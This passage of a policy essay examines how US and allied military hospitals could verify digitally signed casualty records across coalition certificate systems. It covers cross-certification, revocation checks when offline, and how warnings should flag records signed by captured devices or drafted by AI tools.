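A wounded American may reach an allied aid station first, or an allied medic may send a patient to an American hospital. DoD's instruction *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (May 2023) contains the rules for the United States and its allies to accept each other's certificates.

The Pentagon runs a separate certificate system, the U.S. Coalition PKI, for networks it shares with partners. The instruction lists artificial intelligence among the non-person entities that may receive these certificates, so an AI tool could have its own identity on those networks. That permission does not tie the certificate to a particular model or version.

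Coalition certificates give access only to the shared networks. A record would have to cross a gateway to reach a hospital on another US network. If the gateway replaced the original signature with its own, the hospital could check only the gateway's signature.

Some allies use their own certificates. The United States and its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) can cross-certify their systems by each signing a certificate for the other's authority. An American system can then trace a British medic's certificate back to an authority it already trusts. A DoD change log from 2018 lists an updated cross-certificate, apparently for Australia's defence organisation.

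Other countries, and NATO as an organisation, need approval case by case. They must show that their certificate rules match American ones, have a US sponsor with a reason to accept their certificates, pass technical tests and a risk review, and sign an agreement. The Pentagon then has 60 days to publish the partner's certificates. A country that joins an operation at short notice could hardly finish this process before its medics start treating casualties.

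American systems must also check whether a partner's certificate has been revoked before accepting it. A field hospital without a connection could only check a cached list of revoked certificates, and it would need one from every ally whose medics send it patients.

NATO's arrangements are harder to establish. Under its federated networking approach, countries connect their own networks using shared standards. NATO's *NISP Baseline 16 Catalogue* (2024) notes that the alliance keeps its products on interoperability standards on "protected non-public websites", although the licence lets users redistribute them. Public sources do not make clear what the federated networking rules require for certificates or whether they name AI systems. There seems to be no public account of an allied hospital checking a signature on an American casualty record. American units ran the triage test in Poland,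 though partners from Poland, Germany, Britain, Estonia, Spain and Türkiye observed and supported it.

### Refusing a record or showing it with a warning

If the hospital rejects both of the soldier's records, it loses the time the tourniquet was applied. At 18:00 the surgeon needs to know that the leg has had almost no blood supply for nine hours. AFMC describes an exercise in which patients arrived in California from the Pacific, and the receiving teams needed a complete history from three or four earlier facilities. The patients were simulated, so the exercise cannot measure how often a missing record causes harm.

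Some Pentagon rules favour refusing access. Tenable's *CCI 001991*, a security company's list of rule titles, includes one that requires a network gateway to deny access when revocation data is unavailable. This makes sense for requests for records, because a hospital cannot take back data it has released to a captor. But when a record arrives at the hospital, staff can read it, keep it separate from the main chart and remove it later. The hospital could therefore be strict about requests and still show doctors incoming records, with an emergency override that logs who used it.

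The warning should describe the problem. For record A, it might read: "Signed by a device captured at 10:00. Another device confirmed this record at 09:15." For record B, it might read: "Signed by a device captured at 10:00. Nothing confirms that this record existed before then." The doctor could ask the soldier about ketamine, or use another anaesthetic if the soldier is unconscious. Believing a false allergy would do fairly little harm here. If record B had instead marked a known allergy as a mistake, believing it could kill the soldier, so software should not delete an allergy based on an unconfirmed record.

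Warnings lose their effect if every record from a disconnected unit carries the same warning. Late arrival alone is normal in the field and probably needs only a small label. A captured device or two conflicting records should trigger a message that the doctor has to read.

A confirmed record can still be wrong. At the accuracy measured in the Army's trials, mistakes by AI tools would probably be much more common than enemy forgeries. The crew's receipt for record A would be just as valid if the tool had recorded the wrong leg or time. The surgeon can see which leg has the tourniquet, but not when the medic put it on, so the screen should also show whether the medic checked that time or only accepted the draft.
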